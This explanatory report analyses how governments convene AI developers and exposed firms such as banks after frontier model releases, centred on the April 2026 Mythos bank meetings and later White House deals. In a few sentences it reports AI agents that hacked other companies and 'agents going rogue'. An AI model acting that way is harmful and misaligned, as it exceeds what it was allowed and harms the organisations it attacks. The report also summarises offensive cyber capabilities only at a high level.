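# Government meetings with companies after a frontier AI model release: how they are called, run and judged

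## What these meetings are and who takes part

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capabilities are at or near the highest of any model when it is released. Developers are the companies that train and release these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, ministers, central bankers and White House officials have repeatedly held private meetings about the models' risks, sometimes with developers and sometimes with companies that a new model could harm. Such a meeting is a convening, which means that officials call it, choose the companies and hold it outside any formal rule-making, hearing or enforcement procedure.

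The public learns more about some of these meetings than others. When US Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google on 4 May 2023, the White House published a readout (a short official account) the same day, with the names of the ten officials and four executives who took part. On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks. That meeting became public only later in the week, when Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported it, citing unnamed people. The Federal Reserve declined to comment.

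### How a convening differs from formal procedures

In a public consultation, a government publishes a proposal and anyone may comment on it. American agencies generally have to do this before making a binding rule, and a court can throw the rule out if the agency ignored serious objections. At a convening, only the invited companies can object, and outsiders rarely learn what they objected to. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a system for testing new models before release, was made without a consultation. Large AI companies worked closely with the White House on the order and on the framework for carrying it out, according to CNN, while the government keeps the framework's details from the public and treats many of its standards as classified.

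A legislative hearing usually takes place in public and leaves a transcript. A committee of the US Congress can subpoena a reluctant witness and take testimony under oath. At a convening, company executives meet executive-branch officials behind closed doors, and the public depends on a readout, a company statement or a leak to learn what was said. A convening is still an executive-branch meeting when a legislator attends. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson came to Trump's White House lunch with AI executives on 29 September 2026, but he was there as a guest.

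Only an authority that already oversees a firm, such as a bank supervisor, can give it supervisory instructions. The European Central Bank gave euro area banks until the end of October 2026 to submit plans against AI-driven cyberattacks, including better backups and recovery, according to Vesti.bg's *Страх от ИИ удар по банките*, a Bulgarian account of Reuters reporting. Supervisors can also begin by asking for information. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that the US Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators had been asking banks how they limit and shut down AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. The regulators had imposed no specific requirements at that stage, according to Vesti.bg.

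Being called to a meeting does not by itself require a company to submit a plan. For a bank, though, the call is closer to a requirement than it formally appears, because a chief executive who hears from the chair of the Federal Reserve knows that the Fed's examiners will be back next quarter whatever happens at the meeting.

A legal order binds a company, which can challenge it in court but has no equivalent appeal against a meeting. Earlier in 2026, after a dispute over safety guardrails, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars the military and organisations working with it from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued, and in April a federal appeals court declined, for the time being, to suspend the designation. The June executive order is also a legal instrument, but it binds federal officials. Developers take part voluntarily, so the administration still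 had to persuade them, and it brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to the White House on 4 August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

Officials who only want to spread a warning can publish it instead of calling a meeting. On 2 December 2026, three US cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A public bulletin reaches small firms that would never be invited to a meeting, but it also reaches attackers and gives officials no chance to hear what the recipients intend to do.

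### Three purposes

Officials have used these meetings to question developers, agree terms with them and warn exposed firms. An exposed firm is one that did not build the model but could be harmed by its use, such as a bank whose software the model could be used to attack.

- **Warning exposed firms:** at the April 2026 meeting Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure that the banks knew of the risks from Anthropic's model Mythos, and from similar models to come, and were taking precautions.
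- **Questioning developers:** in May 2023 Harris and her colleagues raised with four chief executives how open they were about their systems, how anyone could test those systems and how well they guarded them against attack.
- **Agreeing terms with developers:** at the lunch of 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which covers independent audits and internal controls.

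The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They signed a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and that the government cannot enforce as such. The commitment is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), and the administration had by then given no details of how the companies were to carry it out.

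Knowing a meeting's purpose helps in judging its result. A meeting called to warn companies has worked if they fix something they would otherwise have left alone, even if nobody signs anything. A negotiation has failed if it produces a signed text but no change in conduct. Meetings held to question companies are the hardest to assess from outside, because any gain is in what officials learned. The May 2023 readout records one promise by the chief executives, to "continue engaging" with the administration. That is about what one would expect from a first conversation, though it would be close to nothing as the result of a negotiation.

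Many meetings have more than one purpose. On 3 December 2026, US officials met the Accord's signatories to set dates for auditors and controls, and the two sides also went over the previous day's assessment of the cryptography discoveries, according to CNA (2026).

### How a developer releases a model

What officials can usefully ask for depends on who already has the model. Developers release models in three main ways.

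A developer can restrict a model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, which it said could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to a small group of technology and finance firms, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could secure important systems before comparable models became widely available. A restricted release gives officials time to warn firms outside the group, ask the developer to admit more of them, or ask it to postpone a wider release. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". It is unclear how much the government was responsible for that restraint, since Anthropic had its own reasons for caution and had chosen the narrow release itself. Restricting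 access also angers those left out. European banks and regulators complained about their limited access to Mythos and feared that American banks would get the newest models first, Vesti.bg reported.

More often, the developer releases a closed model, which runs on the developer's own computers and is available to the public only through its service. Attackers can use that service too. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had likely used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, along with a Chinese-developed agent, in a hack on South Korean banks. Meeting with the developer is still worthwhile after the release because officials have to persuade only one company, which can block an account, switch off a capability or withdraw the model the same day.

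The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download. Users can then run and modify the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A meeting with the developer can therefore change the release only if it happens beforehand. After the release, the useful companies to invite are those exposed to the model's risks. According to CNN, it was still uncertain on the eve of the August 2026 meeting whether the new American framework would cover open-weight models.

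That framework adds an earlier step, pre-release access, in which government testers get a model before the public does. Under the June order, the government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). CNN and the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) instead count the 30 days back from the general release. The difference matters for a model like Mythos, whose first users were partners, because on BGR's reading the government would get the model before they do.

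### The official bodies and their powers

Six bodies recur in these meetings. The table gives their ordinary powers over the two kinds of company that officials invite.

| Body | What it is | Over developers | Over banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Finance ministry | No general power to stop a model's release | Indirect: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau within it, supervises national banks |
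| Federal Reserve | US central bank | None as developers; some reach over services that outside suppliers perform for banks | Examines banking groups, can order changes, and helps to set capital requirements |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy | Advises and coordinates; cannot issue orders to companies | The same |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing and standards centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology | Tests models by agreement with developers; cannot block a release | None |
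| UK AI Security Institute | Research and testing body within the UK government's technology department | Tests models by agreement with developers; cannot block a release | None |
| Bank of England | UK central bank, which also supervises banks and insurers | None as developers; can oversee a supplier that the UK Treasury has designated as critical to the financial sector | Can demand information, impose requirements and fine |

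Officials resort to meetings partly because the authorities with power over banks have almost none over the model that worries them, and the institutes that know most about the models cannot compel anyone to act. Supervisors also do not always use the powers they have. Vesti.bg reported that British supervisors have encouraged the largest banks to study recovery systems wholly separate from their main technology but, because these systems are expensive, plan to work with the banks on them without imposing new requirements for now.

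The June order gave an intelligence agency a role. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision on which models fall under the testing framework, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The signed version added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the director consults. The order did not settle who speaks for the government. In early August, people at the AI companies told CNN that the White House had designated nobody to lead its dealings with them, while the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were each heading parts of the work.

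Trump responded on 4 October 2026 by announcing a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and the Pentagon had already used its purchasing power against Anthropic. Developers therefore meet officials with more leverage over them than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has, even when the meeting is voluntary.

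### The main meetings, May 2023 to December 2026

The bank meetings of April 2026 were closely tied to a model release, but most of the others were not. The May 2023 meeting took place seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, but its readout is about AI risks in general. The later 2023 meetings were part of a campaign for voluntary commitments. Seven companies made these commitments in July, and officials extended them to more companies in September, according to a copy of the White House fact sheet on Longterm Wiki.

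The August 2026 meeting came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other companies. It also came three days after the June order's 60-day deadline for the framework, and the deadline explains the date at least as well as the incidents do.

The day before the September lunch, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but only the timing connects this news to the lunch. CBS News' *Trump, Johnson to meet with AI execs at White House* (2026) and Rugaber and colleagues place the lunch in the context of executives' warnings about the pace of AI development. Rugaber and colleagues also cite mounting reports of agents going rogue. Clayton's visit to Silicon Valley in October followed his appointment. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *“白宫 AI 沙皇”履新第一站定在硅谷*, relaying Bloomberg, described those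 meetings when they were still planned. The Bank of England's meeting also appears below as a plan.

| Date | Meeting | Main purpose | What it followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2023 | Harris and senior officials with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google | Questioning | Release, loosely (GPT-4, seven weeks earlier) | White House |
| 21 July 2023 | White House with seven AI companies | Agreeing terms | No single event | Longterm Wiki |
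| September 2023 | Commerce Secretary, White House chief of staff and others with further AI companies | Agreeing terms | No single event | Longterm Wiki |
| 7 April 2026 | Bessent and Powell with heads of systemically important banks, those whose failure could endanger the financial system | Warning | Release (Mythos, to selected partners) | Bloomberg |
| 10 April 2026 | Bank of Canada with major banks and financial firms | Warning | Release (Mythos) | Bloomberg |
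| Planned as of 10 April 2026 | Bank of England with bank and insurance executives | Warning | Release (Mythos) | Bloomberg |
| 4 August 2026 | White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others | Agreeing terms | Incident (hacking by AI agents), and a deadline in the June order | Nolan; CNN |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump's lunch with technology executives; six companies sign the Accord | Agreeing terms | Cancelled release (GPT-6.1 Astra), by date only; also incidents | Rugaber and colleagues; Duball |
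| Planned as of 8 October 2026 | Clayton with the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Introductory | Clayton's appointment | IT之家 |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials of the AI task force with the six signatories | Agreeing terms | The Accord; also the cryptography disclosures | CNA |

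## Deciding whether a new model calls for a meeting

Officials should call a meeting when it can reduce a risk sooner than a letter, a technical bulletin, a supervisory instruction or an order. Even a dangerous model may not call for a meeting, because one may add nothing useful.

### What the alternatives do better

A letter can reach every bank in a country on the same afternoon, and it leaves a record of what officials asked for. But it gives recipients no chance to ask questions, and a chief executive may just forward it to the security team. A bulletin works well for a flaw with a known fix, since engineers can install the fix without their chief executive's help, but a bulletin about an unfixed flaw would mostly help attackers.

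A supervisory instruction makes sense once officials know what they want firms to do and intend to check that they do it, but it takes longer to prepare than a meeting. A phone call may be enough if the developer is willing to delay a release, but officials need an order, and a law that permits one, to stop a release against the developer's will.

A meeting is the best tool in a fairly narrow situation, when officials know something they cannot safely write down, a few people control the money and staff needed to respond, and officials want those people's answers quickly. A meeting may also settle an argument inside a company. For example, a security chief who has spent months asking to take an old system offline may get permission the day after the chief executive hears from the central bank.

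### Five questions to ask before calling one

1. What can the model do that earlier models could not?
2. Who says so, and has anyone without a stake in the answer checked?
3. Who is exposed, and do they already know it?
4. How long will it be before others have the same capability?
5. What could the people invited do differently next week?

The order matters because the early questions take little work to answer and can end the inquiry. If the model does nothing new, officials don't need to work out who is exposed to it. Officials are most likely to skip the fifth question. If they cannot name an action, they should wait until they can, or send what they know to someone who can use it.

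### What officials could know about Mythos on 7 April 2026

Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Their decision to call the meeting should be judged only on what officials could have learned by then.

Anthropic claimed in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, nearly all without human steering. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

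A criminal can do little with a flaw without an exploit, a method of attacking through it. According to Anthropic, engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, repeated this account on 15 April.

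The link to banks was an inference, as Bloomberg noted that none of Anthropic's examples related specifically to financial institutions. The closest was an attack on a web browser that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. But banks use browsers and servers like everyone else, so officials could be worried without a bank-specific example.

Nearly all the public evidence on 7 April came from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in its model looking powerful, but outsiders could check some of it. Maintainers of the affected software had already repaired the flaws in the three examples, so outside experts could examine them. For many other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it had found without revealing the details now. Officials could also have telephoned the companies that had access to the model,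 Mythos, through Anthropic's restricted-access programme, Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included Google and Microsoft, and many partners had been using Mythos for several weeks.

Officials had private information as well. Anthropic said it had been in "ongoing discussions" with the US government about what the model could do in attack and defence, though neither side has published the details. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concluded that the bank meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions", which is plausible but is an inference. Newsmax's *Scott Bessent Warns Banks on AI Cyber Threat* (2026), relaying the New York Times on 10 April, reported that leading technology companies had also been briefing the administration, but did not say whether they had done so before the meeting.

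Knowledge of the model probably varied across the government. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) reported that the announcement prompted intelligence agencies to discuss how such tools might help friends and adversaries. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that on 16 April, nine days after the bank meeting, the White House and Anthropic were still discussing the model's use within the federal government. Many officials were therefore probably relying on the developer's description.

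The UK AI Security Institute's independent test of Mythos became public only after the announcement. The institute set the model a simulated network attack of 32 steps, which it finished in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate on that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. The result is still good evidence that Mythos could carry an intrusion through from start to finish, which is much harder than finding a single flaw. It is weaker evidence of what Mythos could do to a bank, where security staff might spot an intruder partway through and disconnect the machine. The test did not show how often they would do so, or whether the model could move money or halt payments.

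JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the launch partners that Anthropic named. More than 40 other organisations had access, and some may have been banks, but the other large lenders still had some reason to want a briefing. They did not need to be told that AI makes hacking easier, since JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had already written to shareholders that AI would probably make cyber risk worse.

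Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported for the news outlet Semafor that banks' warnings about the systems the Federal Reserve uses to move money between them had also helped draw Bessent into the subject. The banks feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money. The report appeared on 26 June, relied on unnamed sources and dated the warnings only to earlier in the year. The warnings may have reached Bessent before 7 April and made him more ready to act on Anthropic's news, but the report does not establish that.

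A payment system matters more than any one bank's website because so many firms depend on it. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), published on 7 May, explains that financial firms share software, cloud services and payment networks, so an attacker who finds one weakness may be able to use it against many of them at once. That analysis came a month after the meeting, but central bank officials very likely understood the risk already.

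The banks probably had months to prepare before other models matched Mythos. Anthropic said only that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread. Bessent told Fox News in early May that he expected similar advances from other AI companies (*Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*). The UK Institute had estimated that open-weight models were six to ten months behind frontier models in cyber capability, and later cut that to four to seven, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, an October account of a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's. Counting from the announcement, open-weight models would catch up between October 2026 and February 2027 on the older estimate, and between August and November 2026 on the newer one. A rival's closed model could come sooner, and a theft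 of Mythos itself would have removed the delay.

Sullivan & Cromwell recommended that companies list all their devices and applications, install patches (software repairs) faster, question their suppliers, divide their networks so that one break-in could not spread, and get better at detecting intruders. The firm added that none of these measures was new. But chief executives can change priorities within a week, by approving overtime for engineers or letting them shut down a service for repairs. That is the best answer to the fair question of why the heads of the largest banks had to hear familiar advice from the Treasury Secretary.

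On this evidence, officials were right to warn the banks, but the case for doing it in person on the day of the announcement was weaker, because Mythos was in restricted release and Anthropic had disclosed no flaw specific to banks. But a quick meeting was easy to arrange, since many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry gathering. Bessent later called the meeting "less dramatic" than it had seemed.

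Anthropic's claims about finding flaws have since held up fairly well. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. That figure comes from the developer and was not available in April.

### What delay costs

International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures from October 2026 suggest that defenders have very little time. In more than 70% of reported cases so far in 2026, software providers had almost no time to repair a vulnerability before attackers exploited it (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, the IMF's summary of its report). The share was less than half as large in 2021, when providers typically had close to 300 days.

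These percentages are shares of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, not of all flaws. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, relaying the Financial Times, described the fast cases as those in which exploitation began on or before the day the flaw became public, and put their share at about 20% in 2018. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reported a rise of 20 percentage points in the past year. This implies that the share was already about 50% in 2025, so much of the increase came before Mythos. The security company Rapid7 also found little direct sign of AI in its figures for the third quarter of 2026. Only 8% of the reporting it tracked described AI as a working part of an attack, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

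The IMF's figure supports holding meetings about how to limit damage, rather than simply meeting as early as possible. When attackers strike on or before the day of disclosure, a bank usually has no patch to install, even if its chief executive was warned early. Divided networks, good detection and tested backups can still limit the damage. A meeting that produces only a promise to patch faster will not address most of the cases that the IMF counted.

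In the remaining cases speed does help, and firms are slow to patch. Moody's found that they took a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days to fix flaws with no known attacks. The data are from February 2026, so they roughly describe the situation officials faced in April. Holding a meeting two days earlier makes little difference to an 87-day delay unless the meeting also persuades firms to patch faster.

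### An invented case: ten days' notice

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a developer tells a finance ministry that it will release a closed model to the public in ten days. In the developer's tests, the model wrote a working exploit for a program that staff at twenty large banks use to log in from home. The program's maker can give the banks a patch in confidence from day 2 and will publish it on day 10, when the model comes out. Testing and installing the patch takes a bank eight days if it treats the patch as urgent and 21 days if it follows its usual routine. A bank that starts on day 2 would therefore finish on day 10 or day 23.

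| Meeting | If news of it leaks | If the developer is wrong | Banks finish patching | Days at risk after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No meeting to leak | No urgent work wasted | Day 23 | 13 |
| At once, day 1 | Attackers may learn which program to search, nine days before the public patch | Banks do urgent work for nothing and may discount the next warning | Day 10 | 0 |
| Release day, day 10 | Little remains secret | Government testers have had ten days to find the mistake | Day 18 | 8 |
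| Three days later, day 13 | Almost nothing remains secret | Outside users have probably found the mistake too | Day 21 | 11 |

Meeting at once avoids thirteen days of risk, compared with only two for a meeting three days after release. Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure. Banks that first hear of the problem on release day would still be working on it when that week ended.

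The ministry could get the same result without the immediate meeting that the table seems to favour. On day 1 it could send a confidential message to the twenty security chiefs, who could begin urgent work when the patch arrives and finish by day 10. Meanwhile, government testers could check the developer's claim. The ministry would call in the chief executives only if security chiefs reported that they could not get the staff or the downtime. If it did so on day 4, the banks still waiting for approval would finish on day 12, and officials could ask the developer to postpone the release by two days. Compared with an immediate meeting, fewer people would know the secret in the first days, and a false alarm would do less harm.

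The answer would change if the program's maker had no patch until day 20. An early meeting would then tell more people about the flaw without letting the banks patch any sooner, so it would help only if they could switch the program off. If the model were open-weight, officials should use their first call to ask for a delay in its release, because the weights can't be recalled once they are published.

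### Signs of a badly timed meeting

Officials probably met too early if they knew only what the developer had told them, a test result was due within days, and the firms left with nothing to do until it arrived. They met too late if the firms had already learned the main points from the press or their own engineers, or if attackers were using the flaw before the invitations went out.

A meeting held for show is easier to recognise, because officials publicise it before they have an agenda, invite famous executives who do not control the response, and ask nobody to do anything by a particular date. Secrecy removes the most obvious motive for staging a meeting, which is publicity, but it does not prove that the meeting was serious.

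By these signs, the Mythos meeting was probably not for show, since officials did not announce it. Its timing could be criticized as either too late or too early. Anthropic had talked to officials before announcing the model, so they might have warned the banks sooner if the company had agreed to let them disclose an unreleased product. But the banks had few new patches to install that week, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found, according to Anthropic's mid-April figures.

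## Choosing who calls the meeting, who is invited and on what authority

Companies take a meeting more seriously when the host can later make decisions that affect them, but they also hide more from such a host. A bank will attend a meeting called by its supervisor, but may say little about the old systems it has failed to patch. Officials should decide whether they mainly want firms to act or to speak openly before choosing a host.

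### The host

| Host | What it can threaten | What it can offer | How the choice fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | Little directly, though it shapes financial regulation and can ask supervisors to follow up | A way into the rest of government | Executives hear an urgent message and nobody checks what they did about it |
| Central bank | Closer examinations and orders for banks; almost nothing for developers | Confidentiality, and knowledge of how banks depend on each other | Banks hide weaknesses from their examiner |
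| Head of government's office | Lost contracts, new rules, public blame | Contracts, influence on policy, public praise | Executives come for the photograph |
| Cyber agency | Usually no more than a public warning | Technical details, and help during an attack | Firms send people who cannot approve spending |
| Legislature | Subpoenas, public hearings, new laws | Changes in the law, such as protection from lawsuits | Members take months to agree on anything |

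A central bank and a finance ministry are well placed to call a meeting together when the companies invited are banks. The minister can get chief executives to attend, and the central bank's examiners can check later what the banks did. Bessent and Powell hosted the April 2026 meeting together. The same pair would have much less leverage over an AI developer, whereas a president's staff can at least speak for the government as a customer and promise or threaten new rules.

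A cyber agency is a better host when engineers need to discuss a particular flaw. It usually can't punish anyone, so firms have less reason to hide their mistakes from it.

Legislators can write the laws that the other hosts lack, but they work slowly. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI in autumn 2023 with technology executives, union leaders and researchers. He and three colleagues published a policy roadmap eight months after the first forum, but Congress did not turn it into a general AI law.

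A host with little formal power over companies can sometimes still get them to act. In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), which had borrowed heavily, was close to failing. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York did not supervise the fund or the investment banks among its creditors, such as Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch. It invited the main creditors to its building anyway, and on 23 September fourteen firms agreed to put about $3.6 billion into the fund in return for a 90% stake. William McDonough, the New York Fed's president, told the House banking committee a week later that the Fed had committed no public money.

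The New York Fed mainly offered rival creditors a neutral place to see what the others were committing. The threat came from the markets, since a forced sale of LTCM's investments would have caused the creditors large losses. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, told the same committee that nobody had pressured the firms, although the banks that the Fed examined may have felt pressured. Bear Stearns, which processed LTCM's trades, refused to contribute. The others wound the fund up by early 2000 and got their money back.

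An AI meeting rarely has such a favourable set-up, because the companies invited usually can't fix the problem themselves that day with money, as the creditors could. Banks, for example, can't repair a flaw in somebody else's software just by spending money.

The White House meeting of 13 January 2022 is closer to the AI cases. In December 2021, the volunteers who maintain Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing, disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over machines running it. A very large number of business applications contain Log4j. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, then invited the large software companies to discuss the security of free software in general.

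In its readout, the White House reminded the companies of an executive order that would allow only firms with secure development practices to sell software to the federal government. That gave it leverage over Microsoft or Oracle, but not over Log4j's volunteers, who had nothing to sell. Four months later, an industry group presented a plan costing about $150 million over two years, for which several companies had pledged an initial $30 million. The meeting did little for Log4j itself, because the patch was already out, but it got large companies to put some money into software they had been using for free.

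### The guest list

**Chief executives or technical staff.** Chief executives can commit money on the spot, as LTCM's creditors had to. But they usually can't say whether their own servers run the affected program, and if they come alone, the engineers get the warning second-hand. Security chiefs can agree on what to do, but then have to ask their companies for a budget. Asking each chief executive to bring the security chief avoids both problems, but it doubles the number of people who know the secret.

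Inviting only the largest firms keeps the meeting manageable and covers most of the customers. But weeks later, attackers may hit a regional bank that wasn't warned, or small firms may complain that the government tipped off their bigger rivals. Officials can't fit thousands of small banks into a room, but they can invite the banks' suppliers. Three companies, Fiserv, FIS and Jack Henry, run the core account systems of most small American banks, so fixing those systems would protect more small banks than inviting a few dozen bankers would.

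**Officials have to decide whether to invite the developer.** If the developer attends, banks can ask what its model did and request access to it. But they will probably be less frank about their weaknesses in front of a company that wants to sell to them, and the developer may use the meeting to promote its products. If the developer stays away, officials have to describe a model they may never have used, and nobody can correct their mistakes. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to answer questions for the first half hour and then leave.

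**Whether to invite outside experts.** Independent testers can tell the other attendees which of the developer's claims they have reproduced. The readout of the May 2023 White House meeting lists only officials and company executives, so any technical challenge had to come from the officials. But outside experts increase the risk of a leak, and many have worked for a developer or taken its money. Regularly consulting a fixed group of them may also trigger advisory committee laws. Government testers are often the easiest choice because they may already have had access to the model before its release.

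The purpose of the meeting should settle most of these choices. To warn exposed firms about a flaw, officials need the people who can repair it and those who can pay for the repair. To question a developer, they need at least one person on their own side who can tell a good answer from a bad one. The Log4j case also supports inviting whoever maintains the software, however small the organization. The Apache Software Foundation, the charity behind Log4j, was on the list for the January 2022 meeting alongside Apple and Google.

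### Why companies attend a meeting they may refuse

No American law requires a company to accept an invitation to these meetings. Some attend because they want the information, and others because they don't want to be the only large firm missing when officials discuss new rules. Banks also want to stay on good terms with their examiners, and developers want to sell to the government.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk shows what a government customer can do. The designation came after Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

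The courts have since disagreed about whether this was lawful. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and violated the First Amendment's free speech protections. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a different procurement law. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California injunction still blocks the broader designation, but that the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its own contracts.

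Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Whatever the outcome, developers now know that a disagreement with one department can be very expensive and that winning in court can take months.

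In China, the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 gives authorities the power to summon the head of a company for a regulatory talk, or *yuetan*, if they find a serious security risk in a network the company runs. The company must then fix the problem as instructed. The regulator can threaten penalties and can give the company a chance to comply before imposing them.

Financial regulators use such talks too. On 2 November 2020 China's central bank and three other regulators summoned Jack Ma, who controlled the payments company Ant Group, and two of its executives. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's planned share sale of about $34 billion, citing the talk as one of its reasons. An American company can much more easily refuse a meeting and sue afterwards, but its chief executive has to guess the consequences of refusing. In a *yuetan*, officials at least tell the company that it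 has a duty to act.

### When persuasion becomes unlawful pressure

Americans use the term "jawboning" for informal pressure by officials to get companies to do what the officials cannot, or do not want to, order. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, gives the example of President Kennedy, whose critics accused him in the early 1960s of using antitrust investigations and Pentagon contracts to stop steel companies from raising prices. Lakier notes that much informal pressure is lawful and that some of it serves democracy, since voters elect officials to argue for things. The constitutional limit applies when officials use informal pressure to suppress speech.

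The U.S. Supreme Court established that limit in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had a commission "to Encourage Morality in Youth", which had no power to punish anyone. It sent book distributors notices listing titles it considered unsuitable for people under 18. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of these notices. In them, the commission thanked the firm in advance for its "cooperation" and usually mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what the firm had done. The firm withdrew the books, including some that the state's attorney general later conceded were not obscene.

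Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice. The Court accepted that Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring the notices, but found that his compliance was not voluntary and that the commission's activities were unconstitutional. A government meeting can also put pressure on a company even if attendance is optional, as the policeman's visits did on Silverstein.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) centred on a closed meeting. Maria Vullo headed New York's insurance regulator and had found real violations in insurance policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members. According to the NRA, she met senior executives of the insurance market Lloyd's on 27 February 2018, told them that she favoured gun control, and said she would be less interested in Lloyd's violations unrelated to the NRA if it stopped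 insuring gun groups. She later sent letters encouraging the companies she regulated to review their ties with the NRA.

In NRA v. Vullo, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the NRA's complaint against Maria Vullo, a New York financial regulator, described a violation of the First Amendment, if true. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at the official's authority, what the official said and how the company reacted. An offer of leniency can also count as coercion, and it was no defence that some of the NRA-endorsed insurance was illegal. Because the case was at an early stage, the Court took the NRA's account as true and did not decide whether Vullo had done what it alleged.

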